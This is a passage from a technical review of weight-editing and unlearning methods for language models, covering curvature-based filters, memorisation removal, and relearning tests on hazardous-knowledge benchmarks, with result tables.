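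Preserving other facts about the edited subject remains a problem for both methods. On RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests this, specificity for Olmo-3-7B was 33.4% with AlphaEdit and 42.3% with FisherEdit, compared with about 73% for both on CounterFact. On most RippleEdits prompts, the models preferred the edit's new answer to the correct one, as if an edited model answered "Lyon" when asked for the currency of France. Identical keys at the subject token would produce this kind of error, and neither a projector on keys nor a penalty on weights can separate identical keys.

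### How far the challenge reaches

The critique seriously weakens the original explanation of AlphaEdit. The projector doesn't provide the promised guarantee, as *BetaEdit* had already shown by measuring leakage, and it can't keep a long sequence of edits stable without a penalty on size. But the 2.7-point gap in specificity still needs explaining, as does the improvement in other methods when Fang, Jiang and colleagues added the projection to them. The critique also provides little evidence about hard protection for past edits, where EvoEdit has its best results, because Yang and colleagues didn't test EvoEdit.

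No direct reply seems to have appeared yet. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* comes closest, since it keeps AlphaEdit's projector but looks for a better penalty strength. It gives AlphaEdit's default strength as 10, while Yang and colleagues give it as 1. The difference probably doesn't matter, since the scores changed so little between 0.001 and 1.

The central objection is weaker against REVIVE, because adding or removing its filter makes a large difference. REVIVE also raised AlphaEdit's generalisation on Llama-3-8B from 56.9% to 90.1% after 10,000 edits, even though AlphaEdit already has a size penalty. The default penalty is therefore not enough for a long sequence of edits, and Yang and colleagues' tests of about 1,000 edits would not have revealed this.

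It is unclear whether REVIVE works because it protects the right directions or because it stops the weights from growing. Over 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the norm of one edited matrix rose from 106 to 20,947 without REVIVE and to 163 with it. The filter removes fewer than 10% of the output directions and an even smaller share of the input directions, so an update spread evenly across directions would lose at most about an eighth of its squared size. That loss is too small to account directly for the difference in growth. More likely, the filter breaks a loop in which early damage leads to larger corrections, which then cause more damage.

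A stronger penalty on size might break the same loop without protecting any particular directions. Zhang and colleagues compare REVIVE with other editing methods, but not with a filter that removes the same number of random directions or a plain penalty tuned to allow the same growth in the weights. Either comparison would show whether the choice of directions matters. Until then, REVIVE's results are stronger evidence for limiting the damage from each edit than for protecting the strongest singular directions in particular.

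## Choosing protected directions by loss curvature

The filters described so far protect directions that many texts use or that a matrix amplifies strongly. Curvature is a more direct guide because it measures how much a weight change raises the loss on retained text. It also links ROME and RepSelect, which both approximate the same formula.

### What a weight change costs

Let Δ be a small change to the weights, written as a long list of numbers. The loss on retained text changes by about

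r · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ,

where r is the retain gradient and H, the Hessian, contains the second derivative of the loss for every pair of weights. Gradient projection removes only the first term. In the second, a step of 0.1 costs 0.5 along a direction with a curvature of 100, and only 0.005 along one with a curvature of 1.

If we measure disruption by the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, the first term is zero because the divergence is at its minimum before any edit. H then equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is the average of Jᵀ B J over the retain text. J measures how fast the model's output scores change with each weight, and B measures how sharply the divergence rises as those scores change.

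*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same matrix by subtracting from the retain loss its linear dependence on the output scores. The remainder is a Bregman divergence, which for the usual next-token loss is exactly the KL divergence. This derivation does not assume that training has minimized the retain loss, an assumption that rarely holds for large language models.

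For language models, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher information matrix, which is easier to estimate. The estimate comes from sampling next tokens from the model's predictions, computing the loss gradient for each, and averaging the outer product of each gradient with itself. FisherEdit uses only the diagonal of a similar matrix, computed from real answers instead of sampled tokens.

### K-FAC and the two covariances

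The full matrix H is far too large to store. The last MLP matrix in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 59 million weights, so its H has more than 3 quadrillion entries. K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, reduces this to 222 million.

The gradient for a single token is g aᵀ. The curvature entry for the weight in row i, column j and the weight in row k, column l is therefore the average of gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ. K-FAC replaces this with a product of two averages:

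average(gᵢgₖ) × average(aⱼaₗ).

The first average is an entry of S, the uncentered covariance matrix of the output gradients, and the second is an entry of A, the uncentered covariance matrix of the activations. If u is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, an edit along u vᵀ has curvature λμ.

These eigenvectors are principal components of the output gradients and activations, so PCA on both approximates the directions of highest curvature. The approximation is closest when the gradients and activations come from retain text, since the aim is to measure damage on that text. CIR and the older version of RepSelect use forget text, so they estimate retain curvature only to the extent that the two kinds of text share directions.

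K-FAC discards information about which activations a occur with which gradients g. Suppose half the tokens have a = (1, 0) and g = (1, 0), and the other half have a = (0, 1) and g = (0, 1). The two weights on the diagonal of the matrix then have a curvature of ½ each, and the other two have none, but K-FAC gives all four a curvature of ¼. An editor using K-FAC would therefore restrict two weights that could change without raising the loss.

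### The best update for a fixed cost

Let G be the sum of the weight gradients over the forget set, as in RepSelect. A small update Δ, now written as a matrix, raises the forget loss by the sum of GᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ over all weights. Under K-FAC its retain cost is

½ tr(Δᵀ S Δ A),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For the update that achieves the most unlearning at a fixed cost, the derivative of the gain must be proportional to the derivative of the cost. The first derivative is G and the second is S Δ A, so G = c S Δ A for some number c. Solving for Δ gives

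Δ = (1/c) S⁻¹ G A⁻¹.

The allowed increase in retain loss determines only the size of the update. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse of a Gauss-Newton matrix is called a Gauss-Newton step. In ordinary training, the gradient and the curvature come from the same data, but here the gradient comes from the forget set and the curvature from the retain set. For a single token, the update is proportional to (S⁻¹g)(A⁻¹a)ᵀ, which filters g and a separately.

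ROME's update includes A⁻¹ (the C⁻¹ of the previous section) but not S⁻¹. If the edit must change the output by exactly v − Wk, minimising the full K-FAC penalty gives the same formula, because S cancels out. S matters earlier, when ROME searches for the value v. Among values that produce the new answer, the one with the smallest (v − Wk)ᵀ S (v − Wk) has the lowest penalty, but ROME's search doesn't use this measure.

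RepSelect's recommended version approximates both inverses using the top 512 components on each side and treats the rest as having the same variance as the 512th. This helps because a plain inverse would greatly amplify the lowest-variance directions, whose variances are also the hardest to estimate.

The variances are approximate because RepSelect takes them from the squared singular values of the summed retain gradient. If different tokens have unrelated gradients, the cross terms cancel on average, leaving the activation covariance with each token weighted by the squared length of its gradient. This weighted covariance is proportional to A only if the gradient's length doesn't depend on the activation.

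### Why low-variance directions can still be useful

For a fixed increase in retain loss, the squared benefit of editing along one direction is proportional to the squared gradient of the forget loss in that direction, divided by the curvature of the retain loss there. These squared benefits add across directions. For activations, a component's average contribution is its variance on the forget data divided by its variance on the retain data.

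In the earlier variance table for Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio was 4.3 for the top ten components and about 0.5 for those beyond rank 400, so a typical top component is a better place to edit than a typical low one. But there are only ten components in the first group and 3,696 in the second. Multiplying each ratio by the number of components gives about 43 for the top ten and 1,800 for those beyond rank 400, out of a total of about 2,540. Some 71% of the available benefit is therefore in components that the forget text uses less than the retain text does. (This estimate ignores the output gradients and treats the components as uncorrelated on retain text.)

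The same would happen if the forget and retain texts had identical activations. Every direction would then have a ratio of 1, and 90% of the benefit would lie beyond rank 400 because 90% of the directions do. Successful edits to low-variance directions are therefore not evidence that the removed content is stored there.

### What low-curvature weights do

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the low-curvature parts of a model's weights and measured what the model lost. They worked mainly with OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and estimated A and S from about 20 million tokens.

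They wrote each weight matrix W in terms of pairs of eigenvectors uᵢ and vⱼ, where each pair has coefficient uᵢᵀ W vⱼ and curvature λᵢμⱼ. They kept the pairs with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total curvature, then set the other coefficients to zero. They did this for two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25.

Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature weights to stop the model from reciting its training data. Earlier studies had linked memorised text to high curvature, but Merullo and colleagues explain that those studies looked at one text at a time. Each memorised text depends on its own directions, so the curvature of those directions is low when averaged over many texts. For example, a direction with a curvature of 1,000 on one text in 100,000 and zero on the rest has an average curvature of 0.01, compared with 1 for a direction that has a curvature of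 1 on every text.

The table compares this edit with two others. BalancedSubnet trains a mask over individual weights using examples of memorised text, and the SVD version removes the weakest singular directions of the weight matrices. The first two columns show how often the model exactly completed 48 tokens of training text or the last 8 tokens of a famous quotation.

| Method | Training text recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
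|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

K-FAC reduced recitation of quotations far more than BalancedSubnet, although nobody had selected those quotations for removal. SVD did almost as well without using curvature, but K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where the quotation scores were 27.7% for K-FAC and 39.6% for SVD. K-FAC also did better in an image classifier that had memorised deliberately wrong labels. Both edits cut the use of those labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, but the classifier gave the correct label 66.5% of the time after K-FAC and 58.9% after SVD.

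Removing weight components is an edit along low-curvature directions, and here it raised perplexity by 20%. Loss rises slowly along these directions, but a large enough movement still does damage.

The effects on other tasks varied widely. The edited model scored 95–106% of the original model's score on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions with the relevant text supplied, 74–86% on questions that required recalling facts, and 66–74% on arithmetic-heavy maths. In one word problem, it wrote the same correct working as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

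These percentages aren't adjusted for guessing, which makes multiple-choice tasks look more robust than tasks with free-form answers. But guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the maths score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% while the computer science score hardly changed (from 26.1% to 26.3%).

After the edit, the model stayed about as accurate on questions about countries' largest cities but lost 78% of its accuracy on questions about companies' chief executives. Merullo and colleagues associate this difference with how often the facts occur in training data, though they ranked the facts using an indirect measure of frequency from an earlier OLMo model.

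Calling the high-curvature end of the spectrum "general" is therefore misleading. "Common" would be a better name, because high average curvature shows that many texts in the sample depend on a direction. Arithmetic is general in the usual sense, since it applies to sums that were not in the training data, yet it depended heavily on the low-curvature weights.

The low-curvature end also contains more than memorised details. Merullo and colleagues say that the drop in arithmetic performance after deleting low-curvature components could reflect the loss of memorised sums or of precise mechanisms that few texts use, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In both cases, an edit could harm arithmetic, as it could rare facts, with little change on average web text. Small edits are much milder than deleting the components, but tests of them should include arithmetic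 and rare facts.

### CrispEdit

CrispEdit fine-tunes a model on new facts and removes the high-curvature parts of each gradient. Before training, it computes A and S from Wikipedia text for the last MLP matrix in five layers. At each step, it rewrites the gradient Q in terms of the eigenvectors, applies a mask M, and converts the result back:

Q′ = U_out ((U_outᵀ Q U_in) ⊙ M) U_inᵀ.

The columns of U_out and U_in are the eigenvectors of S and A, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each entry of M is 1 if λᵢμⱼ is at or below a threshold and 0 otherwise. The best update derived above would divide each entry by λᵢμⱼ, whereas CrispEdit either leaves it unchanged or sets it to zero.

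In the following small example, the cells show the curvature of each pair.

| Output-gradient variance | Activation variance 100 | Activation variance 1 | Activation variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

With a threshold of 1, CrispEdit allows changes to five of the nine pairs. One of these combines the most sensitive output direction with the least used input direction (top right). A filter that removed the top direction on each side would block this pair, even though its curvature is only 0.1.

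Ikram and colleagues first checked their curvature estimates on a small image network, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. They trained it on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing while restricting the updates to low-curvature directions. The Gauss-Newton matrix preserved accuracy on digits nearly as well as the exact Hessian, and K-FAC came reasonably close. Activation covariance alone gave a worse trade-off. Only the method of choosing directions changed, so this is good evidence for including output gradients, but the network was tiny by current standards.

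They then made 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct from each of three datasets. For these scores, another language model judged freely generated answers, whereas the CounterFact scores in the previous section compare the probabilities of two answers. The first two result columns show how often the edited model gave the new answer, first with a template that asks it to answer a question and then with the original prompt alone. Before editing, the model scored 69.5% on MMLU and 73.5% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

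| Dataset | Method | With template | Without template | MMLU | GSM8K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 7 h 19 min |
| ZsRE | CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 4 min |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 37.5 | 5 h 56 min |
| CounterFact | CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 | 3 min |
| WikiBigEdit | AlphaEdit | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 7 h 37 min |
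| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit | 77.0 | 28.4 | 69.3 | 74.0 | 6 min |

CrispEdit preserved the model's abilities far better. The model's average score across five benchmarks fell by less than one point on every dataset. GSM8K scores stayed at or above their original level, so making edits in low-curvature directions did no visible harm to arithmetic in this test. The test had only 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points.

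The editing results are more mixed. Without the template, AlphaEdit did better than CrispEdit on two of the three datasets, by a wide margin on WikiBigEdit, although Ikram and colleagues say that CrispEdit consistently leads on editing performance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the filter's effect, since CrispEdit fine-tunes five layers on all the edits together. CrispEdit-Seq, which takes edits in groups of 100 and adds each group's activations and gradients to the stored covariances, scored 66.5% on CounterFact with the template and 39.1% without it. Both scores are below AlphaEdit's, though CrispEdit-Seq's MMLU score stayed at 67.9%.

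Plain fine-tuning on ZsRE left MMLU at 69.3% but cut GSM8K to 50.0%. Someone who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

### The proof about AlphaEdit

Ikram and colleagues also prove that AlphaEdit's null space lies inside the null space of the Gauss-Newton matrix. If an update leaves a weight matrix's outputs unchanged on every retained input, the model's predictions on those inputs can't change, so the loss has zero curvature along that update. The reverse need not be true, because a change in the weight matrix's outputs may not affect the predictions.

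They conclude that AlphaEdit is too restrictive and therefore gives a worse trade-off. A summary in the paper calls AlphaEdit's space strictly smaller, but the proof allows the two spaces to be equal. Under K-FAC, the spaces are equal whenever S has no zero eigenvalues.

A more practical problem is that the proof concerns exact null spaces, while both methods use thresholds. Yang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's projector removed only a few dozen of 14,336 directions. The results above also suggest that the filter was not too strict, since an overly strict filter would preserve general abilities and make edits fail. AlphaEdit instead made most of its edits with the template and lost 11 to 22 points on MMLU.

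Ikram and colleagues come closer to this explanation when they discuss their experiments. They write that AlphaEdit needs such a loose threshold that its null space becomes a poor approximation, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding. The measured damage comes from the loose version of AlphaEdit that people use, while the theoretical objection applies to the strict version.

AlphaEdit's MMLU losses are surprising because its original tests showed no loss after 3,000 edits in batches of 100. The batch size, the use of an instruction-tuned model or other settings may explain the difference.

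### CurvDelta

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, use the same two covariances both to teach a model new skills and to make it unlearn. They remove the leading eigenvectors on each side separately:

ΔW = P_out δ P_in.

Here P_out and P_in are projections onto the remaining directions, and δ is a matrix that training can change freely. In the small example above, removing the top direction on each side leaves the four pairs at the bottom right. CurvDelta gives up the low-curvature pair at the top right in exchange for a simpler and faster filter.

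GU and CrispEdit both project each gradient before passing it to Adam, whose rescaling can move the update back into protected directions. CurvDelta avoids this by projecting the accumulated change δ before adding it to the model, so the final update stays in the allowed space whatever the optimiser does. In a direct comparison using the same projections, projecting δ gave better forgetting and general performance than projecting gradients before Adam.

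For each matrix, K-FAC's estimate of how much the update raises the loss is at most ½κ‖ΔW‖², where κ is the highest curvature left in the allowed space and ‖ΔW‖² is the squared size of the update. The filter sets κ, but the method doesn't limit the update's size. That size still has to be controlled even when the right directions are protected, as with AlphaEdit's penalty.

To study learning, the researchers trained two models on maths problems and tested them on new problems and on general knowledge. The methods they compared included replay, which mixes ordinary text into the training data.

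| Method | Gemma-3-1B, maths | Gemma-3-1B, knowledge | Llama-2-7B, maths | Llama-2-7B, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 24.2 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 21.3 | 18.1 | 36.0 | 31.7 |
| Replay | 21.6 | 14.4 | 36.6 | 42.5 |
| CrispEdit | 19.0 | 23.4 | 36.0 | 36.9 |
| CurvDelta | 21.2 | 22.9 | 34.7 | 41.8 |

CurvDelta preserved much more knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning but did slightly worse at maths. Replay beat CurvDelta on both measures for Llama but preserved knowledge poorly in Gemma. When the models learned to write code instead, CurvDelta had the best combined score for both models.

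The unlearning results are strongest on TOFU. Llama-3.1-8B was trained with the SimNPO loss to forget 10% of the benchmark's authors. Its general performance fell from 62.7 to 38.9 with ordinary training and to 42.0 with CrispEdit, but was 63.2 with CurvDelta. The probability of the forgotten answers fell from 99.2% to 6.5%, below the 10.6% in a model retrained without those facts.

CurvDelta did less well on MUSE, a benchmark that tests unlearning on real books. The model's score on knowledge it should have kept fell from 69.1 to 55.8, while a retrained model scored 68.6. CurvDelta did better than ordinary training (46.8) but worse than three of the other methods tested.

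On TOFU with a 3-billion-parameter model, Xiao, Liang and colleagues compared a filter that leaves low-curvature directions available for updates with filters that leave the same number of random or high-curvature directions. Many studies of filters lack this random control. With low-curvature directions, forgetting increased at higher learning rates while general performance remained stable. With random or high-curvature directions, performance fell at the highest rate and the model still forgot less. At least in this setting, the results depend on which directions the filter leaves available as well as how many.

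### Cost, data and approximation error

For the last MLP matrix in a Llama-3 8B model, CrispEdit's filter has to store the eigenvectors on both sides and the mask. That is about 281 million numbers, nearly five times as many as the matrix itself. CurvDelta stores only the directions it removes, so removing 1,000 on each side would take about 18 million numbers. It can also project small LoRA matrices without building the full weight change. Both methods can compute the curvature once and reuse it for later edits.

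These methods need surprisingly little text to choose the protected directions. CrispEdit normally used 10,000 samples, but its general performance held up with as few as 100, while removing the projection caused serious damage. CurvDelta used 256 web texts for learning. Such small samples are plausibly enough because the projections depend on the leading directions, which a small sample can estimate fairly well. Dividing by every variance, as in S⁻¹ G A⁻¹, would probably require more text or stronger limits on the smallest variances. The tests mostly measure common abilities, so they don't show that 100 texts are enough to protect rare ones.

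The predicted damage is less reliable than the rankings. Xiao, Liang and colleagues compared the K-FAC estimate with the KL divergence they measured on retain text after unlearning. The estimate was much too low, but both values rose with the learning rate and fell when the filter blocked more directions. An editor can therefore use the estimate to compare settings, but can't rely on the theoretical bound to keep the actual divergence below a chosen limit.

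Several approximations could contribute to the gap. K-FAC separates activations from gradients and ignores interactions between layers, so it can miss damage when edits in several layers reinforce each other. The quadratic formula is accurate only near the original weights, and a long unlearning run may move well beyond them. Ikram and colleagues recomputed the protected directions in their small image network whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%. CurvDelta keeps its directions fixed throughout training, which saves time but makes the estimate less accurate as the weights change.

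## Checking that the content is gone and the capability kept

Curvature estimates can help compare settings, but only tests on the edited model can show what an edit did. These tests have to measure both removal and capability, because a badly damaged model also stops giving the unwanted answers.

### Setting a disruption budget

Researchers usually set a limit on damage to general capability in advance, then compare how much targeted content each method removes within that limit. Sondej and colleagues stop an unlearning run once the KL divergence from the original model's predictions exceeds 0.01 on 128 held-out WikiText passages. Sondej and Yang stop CIR once the WikiText loss has risen by 0.1%.

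These limits aren't equally strict. On text sampled from the original model, the average rise in loss equals the KL divergence. If the loss starts at 2, a divergence of 0.01 would therefore mean a 0.5% rise, five times CIR's limit. On text written by people, the loss can stay level while the divergence grows, because an edit may make some words in the text more likely and others less likely. Sondej and colleagues prefer KL because it is less noisy and rises almost steadily during unlearning.

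A fair comparison of methods requires the same KL budget, because a method can look better just by making a stronger edit. Doubling a small update roughly doubles the forgetting but quadruples the KL, say from 0.01 to 0.04. Comparing one method at a KL of 0.01 with another at 0.04 would therefore favour the second even if the two were equally selective.

The main comparison in the CIR paper sets unequal limits on how much each method may raise the loss, which should favour CIR's competitors. With a limit of 0.1%, neither GradDiff nor Circuit Breakers lowered accuracy by more than 1 percentage point, so Sondej and Yang raised the limit for both to 3% and tuned them again. CIR still removed far more, but the claim that it disrupts the model 30 times less mostly reflects the limits Sondej and Yang chose.

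### What average scores can hide

An average KL of 0.01 could mean a tiny change everywhere, or no change on 99 texts and a KL of 1 on the hundredth. If the original model was certain of a word, a KL of 1 means the word's probability has dropped to 37%. An edit could therefore ruin the model's performance on one narrow subject and still stay within the KL budget.

MMLU averages over 57 subjects, so it can hide a large loss in one of them. After RepSelect removed hazardous biology knowledge, accuracy fell only from 0.640 to 0.638 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.788 to 0.787 in Qwen3.5-9B, and from 0.497 to 0.495 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model. These are very good results, but if every subject counted equally, a fall of 0.002 could also come from a loss of 11 percentage points in a single subject, such as virology. Scores for each subject would show whether this happened.

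Free generation can reveal problems that multiple-choice questions miss, such as repetitive or incoherent text. Sondej and colleagues gave Llama the beginnings of 57 biology web pages and let it write the next 32 tokens. They measured the share of words in the real continuation that also appeared in the model's version, a score called ROUGE-1 recall. The score was 31.3% for the original model and 30.8% after RepSelect. Common words such as "the" count too, so the score would hardly change if the model lost a few details.

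Testing neighbouring facts is the most direct check for spillover. After removing the capital of France, an editor should ask the model for both the capital of Spain and the currency of France, because a filter that protects one can increase the damage to the other. In their experiment on famous people, Sondej and colleagues recorded answers to 275 questions about ten people the model should still know, but they don't report the scores. The earlier results on low-curvature weights also suggest testing arithmetic and rare facts separately.

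### Asking for the removed content

The main removal score in the RepSelect experiments is the answer probability. For each question, it is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens, each computed with the earlier answer tokens supplied. If the token probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the score is 0.1. Small differences compound over a long answer, so a 13% reduction per token leaves about 0.1% of the original probability over 50 tokens.

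A low answer probability shows that the model is unlikely to produce one particular wording. Multiple-choice questions test whether it can still recognise the answer, and after training with Sondej and Yang's first loss functions, it still could. However, a model can also do well on these questions by guessing. Among 21 cybersecurity questions on which relearning had raised accuracy, Sondej and Yang found that the right answer was the longest option in 52%, compared with one of the other seven questions they examined (14%). The sample is small, but it suggests that relearning may raise accuracy partly by restoring the model's skill at guessing.

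### Why relearning tests separation

Sondej and colleagues tested relearning on hazardous biology by unlearning every fact, retraining the model on half of them, and asking it about the other half.

The capitals example shows why this reveals what the edit changed. Suppose that unlearning France's capital subtracts France's activation, (3, 1, 0), from one row of the matrix. France's output falls by 10 units and Spain's by 9. Retraining the model on Spain alone then adds multiples of Spain's activation, (3, 0, 1), to the same row. Adding 0.9 times this vector restores Spain's output and leaves a total change to the row of (−0.3, −1, 0.9). France's output is now only 1.9 units below its original value, so 81% of the forgetting has been reversed without any training on France.

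A filtered edit could instead subtract (0, 10, 0), which also lowers France's output by 10 units but leaves Spain's unchanged. Retraining on Spain then has no error to correct, so it doesn't restore France's output.

The same repair can happen during unlearning if the run also trains on retain text. In one Circuit Breakers run, the model lost accuracy on the cybersecurity questions and then abruptly regained it. Sondej and Yang attribute the recovery to the retain loss, which would restore any general directions that the unlearning loss damaged.

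The test has to include the original model as a control, because fine-tuning can strengthen a behaviour even in a model that was never edited. On answers that encourage animal abuse, RepSelect lowered Llama's answer probability from 15.6% to 12.8%, but relearning raised it to 17.8%, higher than before the edit. Relearning also makes the original model more likely to give such answers, and compared with that control, RepSelect still achieved a small reduction of about 13%.

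### CIR's fifty runs

Sondej and Yang tested the link between disruption and relearning with 50 runs on Llama-3.1-8B and the cybersecurity questions. The runs used variants of CIR with different losses, learning rates and numbers of components. In each run, they recorded the accuracy on these questions at the last point before the retain loss had risen by 0.1%. They then continued unlearning and ran the same relearning test.

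Relearning raised accuracy again, but at most to its level at the 0.1% mark, so it reversed only the forgetting gained after that point. We would expect something similar from the toy example, since forgetting that depends on damage to shared directions should be the easiest to repair.

The threshold itself is less trustworthy because Sondej and Yang found it by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held in these runs. Some threshold will nearly always work. At zero disruption, for example, accuracy is still at its original level, and relearning would rarely raise it much above that. The result is informative because in many runs the model had already forgotten a good deal by 0.1% disruption, but new runs would have to confirm the threshold, ideally with other models and methods.

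A longer CIR run, with a limit of 1%, gained little extra durability. The probability of generating the answers kept falling, so Sondej and Yang argue that unlearning was still having an effect, but one that didn't last. They are responding to the possible explanation that accuracy had already reached the level of guessing and couldn't fall further.

### Which components relearning restores

Xiao and colleagues look for the same effect in the activations. They compare three vectors at the same token: hₒ from the original model, hᵤ after unlearning, and hᵣ after relearning. For the principal component vₖ,

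recovery ratioₖ = ((hᵤ − hᵣ) · vₖ) / ((hᵤ − hₒ) · vₖ).

A ratio of 1 means that relearning completely reversed the movement along that component, and 0 means it reversed none of it. With gradient ascent, the ratio was often above 0.9 for the top components and much lower for the others. The pattern was similar with NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking.

The low ratios are less certain than the high ones. Gradient ascent barely moves the low-variance components, so each of their ratios is one small number divided by another. If a component moved by 0.01 during unlearning, a random change of 0.005 could make its ratio very different.

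Their Theorem 2 predicts that after T steps of relearning,

recovery ratioₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T),

where σₖ² is the component's variance and c is a constant. With variances of 100, 4 and 1 and cT = 0.03, the three components would recover by 95%, 11% and 3%. The third would need 100 times as many steps as the first to recover by 95%.

Like Theorem 1, the proof assumes that spillover is complete and equal in all directions, so the speed of recovery along a component depends on how strongly the relearning loss pulls that component back. The proof has a gap here because it shows only that the gradients are typically larger along high-variance components, not that the loss pulls those components back more strongly.

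Xiao and colleagues give a better argument in an appendix explaining CIR. Near a minimum of the relearning loss, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the remaining displacement along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, so about exp(−ηλT) of it is left after T steps. Under K-FAC, λ is the product of an activation variance and an output-gradient variance, so relearning quickly reverses changes along the top components of both the activations and the output gradients. If the relearning text doesn't use a direction at all, λ is zero and the change stays, as it did for France. The argument assumes the original weights are at a minimum of the relearning loss, which is only roughly true.

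### MCU with and without CIR

Xiao and colleagues used these ideas to motivate MCU, which removes the top components inside the unlearning loss. They retrained each unlearned model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the remaining 20%. The table gives percent accuracy on those questions after relearning, except for the original model, whose scores are from before any training. Lower is better, and guessing gives about 25%.

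| Method | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 53.9 | 48.7 | 54.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5 | 47.6 | 37.4 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 43.3 | 39.5 | 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

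Adding MCU to a plain loss lowered accuracy after relearning by an average of 3 points, whereas adding CIR lowered it by 15.5. Adding MCU on top of CIR lowered it by another 6 points on average. MCU leaves the shared activations in the update, so it probably needs CIR to keep the repairable damage small.

The runs with CIR had the tighter stopping limits, so the difference in limits doesn't explain CIR's advantage.

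Xiao and colleagues also report the gap between accuracy before and after relearning, but accuracy after relearning is the better score because the gap can also shrink when the model forgets less to begin with. With RMU and CIR on the cybersecurity questions, adding MCU cut the gap from 22.5 to 11.6 points, but about a third of that improvement came from higher accuracy before relearning (31.7% instead of 28.0%).

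They controlled for this by comparing checkpoints that had forgotten the same amount. With MLP Breaking and CIR, adding MCU still lowered accuracy after relearning, from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology. The sizes of these reductions are uncertain because there were only about 41 questions on cybersecurity and even fewer on biology, but the direction was consistent. Adding MCU also lowered accuracy after relearning by 5 to 9 points on both subjects in Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

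The choice of components to remove also matters. CIR alone gave 37.2% on cybersecurity after relearning. Also removing the top components inside the loss lowered this to 31.6%, while removing a lower-ranked group gave 36.9%. Removing random directions did not help, at 37.6%.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) sometimes did equally well without choosing any components. It looks for weights at which small changes don't undo the unlearning. When it was combined with MLP Breaking and CIR, cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was 28.5%, better than MCU's 31.6%, but WikiText loss rose by 0.5% instead of 0.1%. Avoiding top components may therefore not be the only way to make unlearning last.

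### RepSelect's results

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL on 15 combinations of three models and five datasets. After relearning, RepSelect had the lowest answer probability in all 15. Its reduction relative to the original model was 4 to 40 times that of the best competitor, with a median of 10. Ratios like these depend heavily on how close the competitor's reduction is to zero, so the underlying probabilities are easier to interpret. For hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B, they were:

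| Model | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

NPO lowered the probability by 2.3 points, and 2.0 of those points remained after relearning, so relearning doesn't explain the difference between the two methods. NPO couldn't remove much before it reached the KL limit. Spillover could explain this, because an edit that changes general text along with its target reaches that limit quickly.

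For animal abuse, several competitors matched RepSelect in Llama before relearning but lost nearly all of their effect afterward. RepSelect also lost much of its effect. In Qwen3.5-9B, it lowered the probability from 12.8% to 9.0%, but relearning raised the probability to 18.3%. RepSelect's results are therefore much stronger for niche knowledge than for this tendency.

The tuning was reasonably fair. Every method had 30 attempts at finding good settings, and the main scores average the ten best. Selecting attempts using the same questions that determine the final score inflates every method's results, but RepSelect's lead was even clearer when using the median attempt. Other recovery tests, including some designed with RepSelect in mind, recovered no more than ordinary relearning did.

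Sondej and colleagues also varied the KL budget for biology in Llama from 0.003 to 0.3. RepSelect's answer probability after relearning fell from 7.7% at the tightest budget to 0.5% at the loosest, while every competitor stayed above 11%. The original model scored 0.713 on MMLU in this experiment, not the 0.640 reported above, so the two sets of MMLU scores aren't comparable. RepSelect scored between 0.687 and 0.704 at budgets up to 0.03, then dropped to 0.614 at 0.1 and 0.494 at 0.3. Guessing gives 0.25, so at the loosest budget the model had lost nearly half its advantage over guessing.

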